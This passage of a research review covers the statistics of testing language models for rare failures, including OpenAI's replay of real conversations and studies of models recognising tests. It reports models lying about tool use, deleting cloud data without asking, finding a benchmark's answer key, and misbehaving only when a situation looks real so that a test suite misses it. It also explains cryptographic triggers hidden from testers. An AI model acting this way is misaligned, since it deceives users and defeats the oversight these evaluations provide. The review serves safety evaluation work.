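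Suites of long, realistic tasks are smaller still. If one of Anthropic's models had stayed inside its sandbox in all 1,800 of the company's scenarios, the result would have supported an escape rate below about 1 in 600, and only for scenarios of that kind. This bound also assumes the tests are independent. A program can produce 3,000 prompts by filling in thirty templates, but if the model treats prompts from the same template alike, they provide little more evidence than thirty independent prompts.

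A failure can also be rare among a model's answers to a single question, because language models choose their words partly at random and may answer differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models with openly available weights. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when the researchers took only its most likely reply to each. When they took 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

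An automatic judge made these decisions, and its rare mistakes also add up over many answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of the requests. Olmo's rate of 17.9% suggests that the judge wrongly flags harmless answers less often than that, at least among the kinds of answer Olmo gives.

### Lower bounds on the evaluator's error

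*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies how far off an evaluator's estimate of deployment risk must be while the failure remains unseen. It considers an unsafe model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on certain trigger inputs, which may be more common in deployment than in testing.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $m$ | Number of tests | 1,000 |
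| $\varepsilon$ | Share of triggers among test inputs | 1 in 10,000 |
| $\delta$ | Share of triggers among deployment inputs | 1 in 10 |
| $L$ | Gap between the unsafe model's average loss on triggers and on other inputs, from 0 to 1 | 1 |

A passive evaluator draws test inputs at random. Srivastava proves that, whatever formula the evaluator uses to turn results into an estimate of the deployment risk, the expected absolute error on at least one of the two models is no less than

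$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The two models' true risks differ by $\delta L$. With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, no test hits a trigger, and the results are the same for both models. The estimate then falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks half the time, and when it does, it is off by at least $\delta L/2$. Multiplying the two halves gives the factor of $1/4$.

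In the example, the bound is $0.025 \times 0.905 \approx 0.023$. The safe model never fails and the unsafe one fails in 10% of uses. For at least one of them, the evaluator's estimate must be off by at least 2.3 percentage points on average. With 30,000 tests, the bound falls to 0.12 points. The constant is cautious, since an evaluator with no information would be off by at least $\delta L/2$ when averaged over the two models.

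An adaptive evaluator chooses each query after seeing the answers to earlier ones, as a red-teamer does. To remove that advantage, Srivastava uses a random hash function, which assigns each possible input a number between 0 and 1, and makes an input a trigger if its number is below $\varepsilon$. The evaluator doesn't know the function, and the numbers of inputs already tried reveal nothing about the next. Every new query therefore hits a trigger with probability $\varepsilon$, however cleverly the evaluator picks it, and $m$ queries hit one with probability at most $m\varepsilon$. The worst-case expected error is at least

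$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

With the example's numbers, this is about 0.00002, a thousandth of the passive bound. The factor in front is $\varepsilon$ instead of $\delta$ because, as Srivastava explains, triggers make up a share $\varepsilon$ of any distribution of inputs, including the one in deployment, when averaged over the random choice of hash function. This construction cannot make failures much more common in deployment than in testing, so the unsafe model's extra risk is only $\varepsilon L$ on average. The theorem therefore does not show that a resourceful red-teamer could miss a failure that affects a tenth of all customers.

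Srivastava uses a secret key to construct a failure that is hidden from adaptive testers but common in deployment. Each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves only if they match under a cryptographic function. Whoever holds the key can produce matching pairs, so every deployment input can be a trigger. A tester without the key has to guess, and each guess succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$ if the parts are $n$ bits long. This result depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and on the tester having no way to compute the function. It describes sabotage by someone who controls the model's inputs after release, a narrower concern than ordinary accidents.

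Srivastava cautions that all of these are worst cases and do not imply that typical trained models contain such triggers. The bounds also do not apply to an evaluator who can read the trigger from the model's internals.

### Forecasting from near misses

Counting failures ignores how close the model came to failing each test it passed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these near misses to forecast failures that no test has produced. It starts from a query's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to that query shows the unwanted behavior. In deployment, most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest $p$. The highest $p$ grows as people send more queries, and the method estimates how fast.

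1. Draw a test set of queries from the distribution expected in deployment, and estimate $p$ for each.
2. Convert each $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and pair each with the share $S$ of queries that score at least as high. In a set of 1,000, the top score has a share of about 1 in 1,000, and the tenth about 1 in 100.
4. Fit a straight line, $\log S = a\psi + b$, to these ten points.
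5. To forecast the worst of $n$ queries, extend the line to $S = 1/n$. The forecast score is $\psi = -(\log n + b)/a$, and reversing step 2 gives the probability, $p = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

A straight line in these units means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log p$ for the worst query by the same factor. If the tenth-highest elicitation probability in a set of 1,000 queries is one in a million, the highest is one in 10,000, and the fitted line passes through both, that factor is 2/3.

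| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 | Forecast |

An evaluator who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures. Yet the forecast is that a million queries will include one that the model fails about one time in fifteen.

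Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The team fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of them and compared the forecast with the actual worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when the team used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

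The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. So the method is usually accurate but sometimes far off, and a developer with a single test set cannot easily tell which.

For most of these experiments, $p$ was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

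The forecast depends on two assumptions. One is that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution. The other is that the tail is of the Gumbel type, for which the line in step 4 is straight. This is one of three types that extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, allows under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues checked the line over at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend it over six, and nobody has checked the last three, though Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation.

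### What a small test set leaves out of the tail

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify three sources of error in the forecast. Fitting a line to a few points adds noise, which tends to make the forecast slightly too high when the line uses ten points. Curvature in the tail can push the forecast either way. The forecast is too low when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set missed.

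They built an example of that third error. A model holds a secret password, users try to extract it, and 0.32% of the attempts use text that an algorithm optimized to break the model. By the formula above, a test set of 44 attempts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these. The fitted line then describes only the ordinary attempts, and you can't tell from their scores that a more dangerous kind exists. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test attempts only from the mildest family of prompts and the deployment attempts from other families, the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

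The team also tested its forecasts on real prompts, using 85,601 toxic ones from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. It forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models tested, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes, by factors between 5 and 246 at each model's worst size. These factors are pessimistic because they come from that size and from only 44 test prompts. Larger models were neither consistently better nor worse. In a related analysis, the team forecast a similar score for ten times as many prompts as it had tested. Those forecasts were clearly too low with 1,000 test prompts and about right with 5,000. For some other properties, such as reply length, the forecasts were usually too high.

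Their remedy is to fine-tune the model to make the forecast more accurate. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game. In the first attempts on the WildChat prompts, the forecast error fell in all twelve training runs, but the models stopped giving usable replies and produced mostly asterisks. A gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and left the models answering normally.

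### Measuring small probabilities with access to the model

Forecasts of this kind need accurate values of $p$ for individual queries, and sampling is a slow way to get them when $p$ is one in a million. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws answers from a distribution where failures are common and then corrects for the change. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, a technique called steering. They draw $k$ answers $x_i$ from this version and estimate

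$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $p_{\text{target}}$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the original and unsafe versions give to the answer, and $h$ is 1 if the judge calls it harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that the unsafe version produces 10,000 times as readily as the original counts for only 1/10,000. The estimates matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

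The team used the method to show how much $p$ depends on wording. They had another model rephrase each request 25 times, without trying to get around any safeguard. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rephrasing. Testing one wording of a dangerous request is therefore weak evidence about other wordings of the same request. The team had no independent check on some of their smallest estimates, such as $5 \times 10^{-12}$, because their comparison sampling stopped at 10,000 answers.

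Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst case among unseen requests, and the prediction was close. They split 7,725 rephrased requests at random, using 30% for fitting and 70% for checking. This made the test easy, because rephrasings of the same request could fall in both sets and the checking set was little more than twice the size of the fitting set.

Importance sampling needs an unsafe version that produces the failure. Methods that extrapolate from activations don't. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared the two approaches on small models of one to four layers. Each method estimated how often a random input would make the model produce a particular next word, for words with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each could run the model 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to produce most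 of these words even once. Wu and Hilton checked the estimates against about 4.3 billion samples.

Wu and Hilton's main extrapolation method splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. This pairing assumes that the two parts are independent, which is not guaranteed. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods were more accurate than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails where nobody can find an input that triggers the behavior.

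*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) builds on this comparison. It breaks a tiny probability into a chain of larger ones, just as a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine successive one-in-ten steps, each of which is easy to measure. It also introduces a scoring rule that can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which suits safety work, where an underestimate is the worse mistake.

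### When no test can reach the failure

These calculations assume that $\varepsilon > 0$. Liu distinguishes rare situations from those outside the support of the test distribution. For the latter, $\varepsilon = 0$, so the probability that $m$ tests all miss the failure, $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, is 1 for every $m$. Srivastava's passive bound stays at $\delta L/4$ however many tests the evaluator runs. Tail extrapolation does not help either, because its line is fitted to scores on the kinds of input in the test set. Importance sampling changes how often the model gives each answer to a query, but the evaluator still has to supply the query.

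Suppose the payment agent's supervisors fail to answer one request in 10,000, but the company's simulated supervisor always answers. Thirty million clean tests would bound the failure rate on answered requests at 1 in 10 million. The bound on the overall rate would still be about 1 in 10,000, because the agent might mishandle every unanswered request. If the company ran 3,000 tests in which the supervisor never answers, and the agent held the payment each time, the failure rate on unanswered requests would be below about 1 in 1,000. Since only one request in 10,000 goes unanswered, these requests would then contribute at most about one bad payment in 10 million requests.

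Those 3,000 tests are easy to run, but the company can write them only if it knows that some requests go unanswered, and it can weight the result only if it knows how often this happens. A record of real use is the natural place to learn both.

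## Testing a model on replayed real conversations

A record of real use shows how often each situation comes up, whereas the writers of a test suite choose how often to include it. Suppose the payment agent mishandles 5% of forged invoices and makes no other mistakes. If the company makes 200 of its 2,000 simulated invoices forgeries, the agent fails on 0.5% of the suite. If it makes 1,000 of them forgeries, the agent fails on 2.5%. In an office where one invoice in 10,000 is a forgery, the agent fails on 0.0005% of invoices.

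A hand-built suite lacks even the guarantee that comes with a held-out score, because no one can specify the distribution that hand-written or hand-picked items came from. Adding more items of the same kind makes the score more stable but doesn't bring it closer to the rate in deployment.

OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests show how far failure rates in testing can differ from those in real use. OpenAI builds the tests from real conversations that earlier models handled badly, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compares the test results with rates from real use. GPT-5.1 produced harassing content in 29.4% of the relevant tests and in 0.07% of its real replies, a ratio of about 400. For disallowed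 sexual content, the ratio was about 125. Test results can also move in the opposite direction from real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell by almost half.

Test items taken from real use are not necessarily a random sample. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real scientific requests to AI agents, describes two others that draw on real users. WildBench contains 1,024 tasks chosen from over a million logged chats because they were challenging. RealClawBench preserves the mix of its source, real sessions between developers and coding agents, but includes only tasks that can be checked automatically. These benchmarks measure how well models do the work, whereas OpenAI's deployment simulation estimates how often a model will misbehave.

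### How deployment simulation works

The method replays conversations that users had with an older model, $Y$, to forecast the behavior of a candidate for release, $X$.

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with $Y$. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. Let $X$ write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
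3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each known kind of misbehavior, and count how often it flags $X$'s replies. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with $X$ and compare.

Williams and colleagues write $r_c(X \to Y)$ for the rate of misbehavior $c$ when $X$ answers openings from $Y$'s conversations, and $r_c(X)$ for the rate when $X$ is in use. Because the openings are a random sample, ordinary statistics give an error bar for $r_c(X \to Y)$. Using $r_c(X \to Y)$ to estimate $r_c(X)$ requires further assumptions, which step 5 tests.

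The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished work the model had not done.

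The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it misses anything that develops as a user and the new model respond to each other. Williams and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### How the forecasts compared with real use

A developer would first want to know whether a given misbehavior will become more or less common. Across three releases, the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where no model failed any test, so the scores predicted no change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16. Only nine of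 the 27 cases concern GPT-5.4, the one release whose outcomes the team had not seen when it made its forecasts.

The simulation also forecasts how often each kind of misbehavior will occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and that the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others, though, so any method that gets their rough order right will produce a high correlation.

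A selection of the GPT-5.4 forecasts shows how much the quality varied. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
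| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The rate of this behavior tripled, but the simulation had predicted a sharp fall, and its forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple.

One of the team's publicly preregistered hypotheses was that the simulation would beat a naive baseline, which assumes each rate will stay where it was for the previous model. The data did not support this ($p = 0.66$). The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, mainly because of the fabricated facts and calculator hacking categories. Williams and colleagues point out that it did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. That comparison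 favors the simulation, because a baseline that predicts no change is bound to do badly where the change was large, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

The team also predicted that the simulation would beat rates estimated from the Challenging Prompts. It did so in 6 of 9 categories ($p = 0.047$), but the way the team reached this result weakens it. The forecasts registered before GPT-5.4's release gave $p = 0.13$. After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, the team registered new forecasts from an improved pipeline, which gave $p = 0.006$. After seeing the outcomes, it corrected an error that had made the Challenging Prompts look worse than they were. The team says that the final result should not count as confirmatory.

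The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behavior in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. An audit of real conversations found none, which supports the hypothesis if the audit catches any behavior that appears at least ten times in the sample. The best evidence that the audit works is that an audit of simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new fault, at least if it is as common as calculator hacking.

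### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. The team separated these two sources of error by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 after release. Any difference between those replays and GPT-5.4's real replies comes from the replay environment. Any difference between GPT-5.4's answers in replays of its own conversations and its answers in replays of GPT-5.2's conversations comes from changed usage.

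Differences between the replay environment and the live product caused most of the largest errors. If the replay had matched the product perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was software that generated replies differently from the live product, which they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging, because engineers can repair a replay more easily than they can predict how people will use a new model. But GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2 by only a few months and served the same kind of chat, so the small error from changed usage between them is weak evidence about a release that changes what people use the model for.

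Usage also changes without a new model. For most kinds of misbehavior, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting its instructions to the models during those weeks. Williams and colleagues conclude that sampling only the most recent conversations may be better.

### Whether a model can tell a replay from a test

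Replays should also give a model fewer clues that it is in a test. The team gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked it to classify each as real use or an evaluation. The team also used GPT-5.2 to search the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks about being in an alignment test and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

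| Source of the transcripts | Classified as an evaluation | Remarks about an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

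The detector seemed to rely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The chain of thought mentions tests less often in replays than in real use. One reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because tool errors and other surprises can trigger such remarks, and replays without simulated tools may contain fewer surprises.

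These figures are strong evidence that a replay looks much less like a test than a hand-built scenario does. They are weaker evidence that a model could not tell a replay from real use, because the detector had to separate real use from evaluations in general rather than from replays specifically. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations. In an actual forecast, a different model wrote the earlier replies, and the experiment did not test whether the candidate notices this.

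### Replaying work that uses tools

Replaying a chat requires little more than the text. A coding agent's session is harder to replay because the agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read files, change them or contact other computers, and those files and computers have usually changed by the time of the replay. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

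Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitator could read the original session, run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, look up past tool responses in a database, and use network services with read-only access. GPT-5.4 then saw a real ending and a simulated ending to each session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the imitator lacked these extra resources and 49.5% of the time when the imitator had them, which is about what guessing would give. The team had tuned the instructions for both the imitator and GPT-5.4 over eight rounds.

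This measure of realism depends on the judge. When OpenAI repeated the comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol with that model as the judge, the simulated ending won only 42% of the time. The imitator can also see what happened in the original session, but this helps less when the new model takes a different route, so the imitation may be least realistic for a model that works in new ways.

The GPT-5.6 study checked its simulation against later events. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When employees began using the model, monitoring showed an increase of similar size. OpenAI later simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra, and its monitor flagged serious misbehavior about half as often as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing two models in the same simulator cancels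 some of the simulator's errors, so these relative results are probably more reliable than the absolute rates.

OpenAI's checks on its ChatGPT forecasts have been less complete. It said it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with actual results because it had changed the pipeline in the meantime. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI calls the method experimental and acknowledges significant biases. It also suggests that an apparent rise in fabricated facts might come from false alarms caused by removing personal details from the conversations. The blogger thezvi objected in *GPT 5.5* that a developer without time to investigate such a flaw has to assume the worst until it does. The objection is fair, since the GPT-5.4 forecast for the same category was too low by a factor of 2.5.

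### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators cannot repeat these studies because the conversations are private. The nearest public equivalent is WildChat (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to share their transcripts in exchange for free access. These people chose to take part and knew that others would read what they wrote.

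Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 public conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. Outsiders usually cannot read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on the deception categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

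*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that public chat data predicted poorly in six categories related to work with tools, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. The WildChat data dates from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for creating scenarios that tempt a model into serious misconduct, and the two rankings of these models were nearly identical (rank correlation 0.97). This might mean that everyday chats can help predict dangerous behavior. But Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or complying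 too readily. If so, a hand-built suite aimed at rare and serious misconduct would largely be measuring those ordinary faults.

### What a replay can certify

Deployment simulation is the closest that testing of frontier models has come to i.i.d. validation. It samples from a distribution that the developer can name, it does not depend on how the model works, and developers can always draw fresh conversations if they have already used the old ones to adjust the model. It directly certifies only the approximate rate at which particular graders flag a given behavior in the replay environment, with conversation openings from a particular period.

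The forecast for hate shows how much that statement leaves out. If the team replayed about 200,000 conversations, the size of its GPT-5.2 sample, the forecast rate of 25.1 per 100,000 means about 50 flagged replies. Sampling error would then allow a true rate between roughly 18 and 33. The actual rate was 39.0, so sampling error was not the main problem. A developer who wants to certify a rate in deployment should widen the interval to account for how far off earlier forecasts were, but one release with blinded forecasts is little evidence for deciding how much to widen it.

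The graders also add uncertainty. They often judge deception from a chain of thought that reveals the model's intent. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there, so a lower count of deception could partly mean that the graders miss more cases. New kinds of misbehavior are also harder to recognize. In one experiment with the monitor for its coding agents, OpenAI removed the description of each known type of serious misbehavior and checked whether the monitor still caught it. The monitor rated fewer than half of the cases serious enough for the level that people mainly review, but it placed 95% at the next level down or higher.

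Replaying conversations is unlikely to reveal very rare failures. OpenAI estimates that the lowest rate the method can detect is about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest using a form of importance sampling to choose the conversations, but this requires some idea of which ones are likely to bring out misbehavior.

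Replaying old conversations cannot test situations that did not exist when those conversations took place. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence about a step change in what a model can do, such as a release with new tools. If the payment company replayed last month's 10,000 large invoices through a new agent, about 50 would have no answer from a supervisor, and these would expose a permissive agent. But if the company also gave the new agent the power to open accounts for new suppliers, none of last month's invoices would test how it used that power.

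## Models that can tell a test from real use

An image classifier can't tell that it is being tested on held-out photographs, because they come from the same distribution as its training photographs. Testers write the items in a frontier test suite, however, so the items can differ from real use, and language models' training data includes a lot of text about how people test AI. If a model notices the difference and acts on it, the test changes the behavior it is meant to measure. Psychologists have the same problem when they study people who know they are being watched.

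Santos-Grueiro's theorem allows for models that can tell a test from real use by giving the agent a signal that correlates with being in a test. How well current models detect such signals, and whether their behavior depends on them, are empirical questions.

### Four things researchers measure

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, whether or not it mentions the test or behaves differently because of it. Researchers look for different signs of this ability, and a model can show one without the others.

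| Sign | How researchers look for it | Example in the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Show the model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test | Labels the simulated invoices as a test when someone asks |
| Internal representation | Compare the model's activations in tests and in real use | Activations differ between simulated and real invoices |
| Verbalization | Search its reasoning and replies for remarks about testing | Writes that the supervisor may be a script |
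| Changed conduct | Alter only the signs of testing and compare what it does | Holds a payment if it suspects a script, and otherwise sends it |

A model's suspicion that it is being tested directly invalidates a result only if it changes what the model does. If the agent writes that the supervisor may be a script but still holds the payment exactly as it would in a real office, the company's result is sound.

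A model can also behave differently in tests and in real use without recognizing that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by UK AISI on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their messages as questions. A suite made up mostly of questions would therefore give the wrong sycophancy rate for users who mostly make statements.

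Recognizing a test does not always make a model look safer. A model may behave worse in a test because it believes that simulated actions hurt nobody. It may deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous skills, or use its knowledge of the test to cheat. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 guessed from a question's form that it came from BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, then found the answer key and used it.

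### How well models spot tests when asked

For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. For each model, they used the best combination of up to five from 20 differently worded questions. They report an AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

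The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. In 2025, Needham and colleagues reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. They used different transcripts and questions, so the two studies together do not show a trend.

By a rough calculation, a model that can tell tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.89 could often pass a test suite and still misbehave in real use. Assume that the model's scores for how test-like a situation seems follow two bell curves of equal width, one for tests and one for real use. If it misbehaved whenever a situation seemed more likely to be real, it would also misbehave in about 19% of tests, and almost any suite would catch it. If it waited for strong signs of real use, it could misbehave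 in about 9% of real situations but in only one test in 1,000. A suite of 300 tests would then miss the misbehavior about three times in four.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on awareness, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The bound holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked, and if the question does not itself make the models suspicious in a way that distorts the ranking.

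The answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. On transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work, GPT-5.4 almost never chose "test" when asked about the motive behind the interaction, but chose it about 90% of the time or more when asked where the interaction came from. Apparently it could regard a task as useful work and still judge that it came from a benchmark.

The style of the replies also affects how real a conversation seems to a model. Six models judged real conversations from each of the six, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's the most like real use. Which model had written the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. The effect remained when the judge itself rewrote up to the last nine messages. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, the older model's style may therefore still affect how real a replayed conversation seems to the new model.

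### Cues from the task and cues from the environment

A model may suspect it is being tested because the task is one it would rarely get in real work, or because the environment is unconvincing, for example if the simulated user behaves oddly. Souly and colleagues separated these causes in their study of research sabotage. They logged their own staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, summarized the tasks, and ran those tasks again in their simulator. Because the real and simulated sessions involved the same kind of task, any remaining difference between them came mostly from the environment.

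When shown one real and one simulated session, most of the models identified the simulated one less often than chance. The best, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But when the team ran its sabotage scenarios in the same simulator, the models could distinguish them from real work, and often gave the high stakes as their reason. The simulator had removed most of the environment's cues, but the task's cues remained.

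Souly and colleagues also counted how often models raised the possibility of a test unprompted. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without a separate reasoning step and 36.3% with one. The figures for the pre-release Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. These counts include brief speculation, and the models often went on to treat the scenario as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the team could not read its reasoning.

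The simulator could also rewind a conversation when the model voiced suspicion and try another approach. A final transcript without such remarks may therefore come from a model that was equally suspicious but did not say so. Souly and colleagues expect this effect to be minor in current models, because the simulator did little searching for such transcripts.

Ordinary faults can also make a model suspect a test. Anthropic monitored internal signs of test awareness while training Claude Opus 4.6, and found that one group of these signs reflected real test awareness in about one in 1,000 transcripts. In some of these, the model had been given an empty database or a false theorem to prove. An evaluator whose simulated tools break can therefore make the model suspicious by accident.

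### What models represent and what they say

Counting a model's remarks about being tested would be an easy way to monitor its awareness if those remarks tracked what the model represents internally. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested whether they do in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, using six open-weight models. They took 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Tim Hua and colleagues and recorded the activations each prompt produced. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator. The researchers averaged the differences within the pairs to get a direction in the model's internal space, then used a new prompt's position along that direction as a measure of how test-like the model represented it to be.

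In every model, this measure separated benchmark questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. That figure somewhat overstates the measure's performance, because it comes from the best of many layers, some of which did worse than chance. The benchmark questions and the chats also differed in topic and style, though the matched prompts make it less likely that the measure reflects only those differences.

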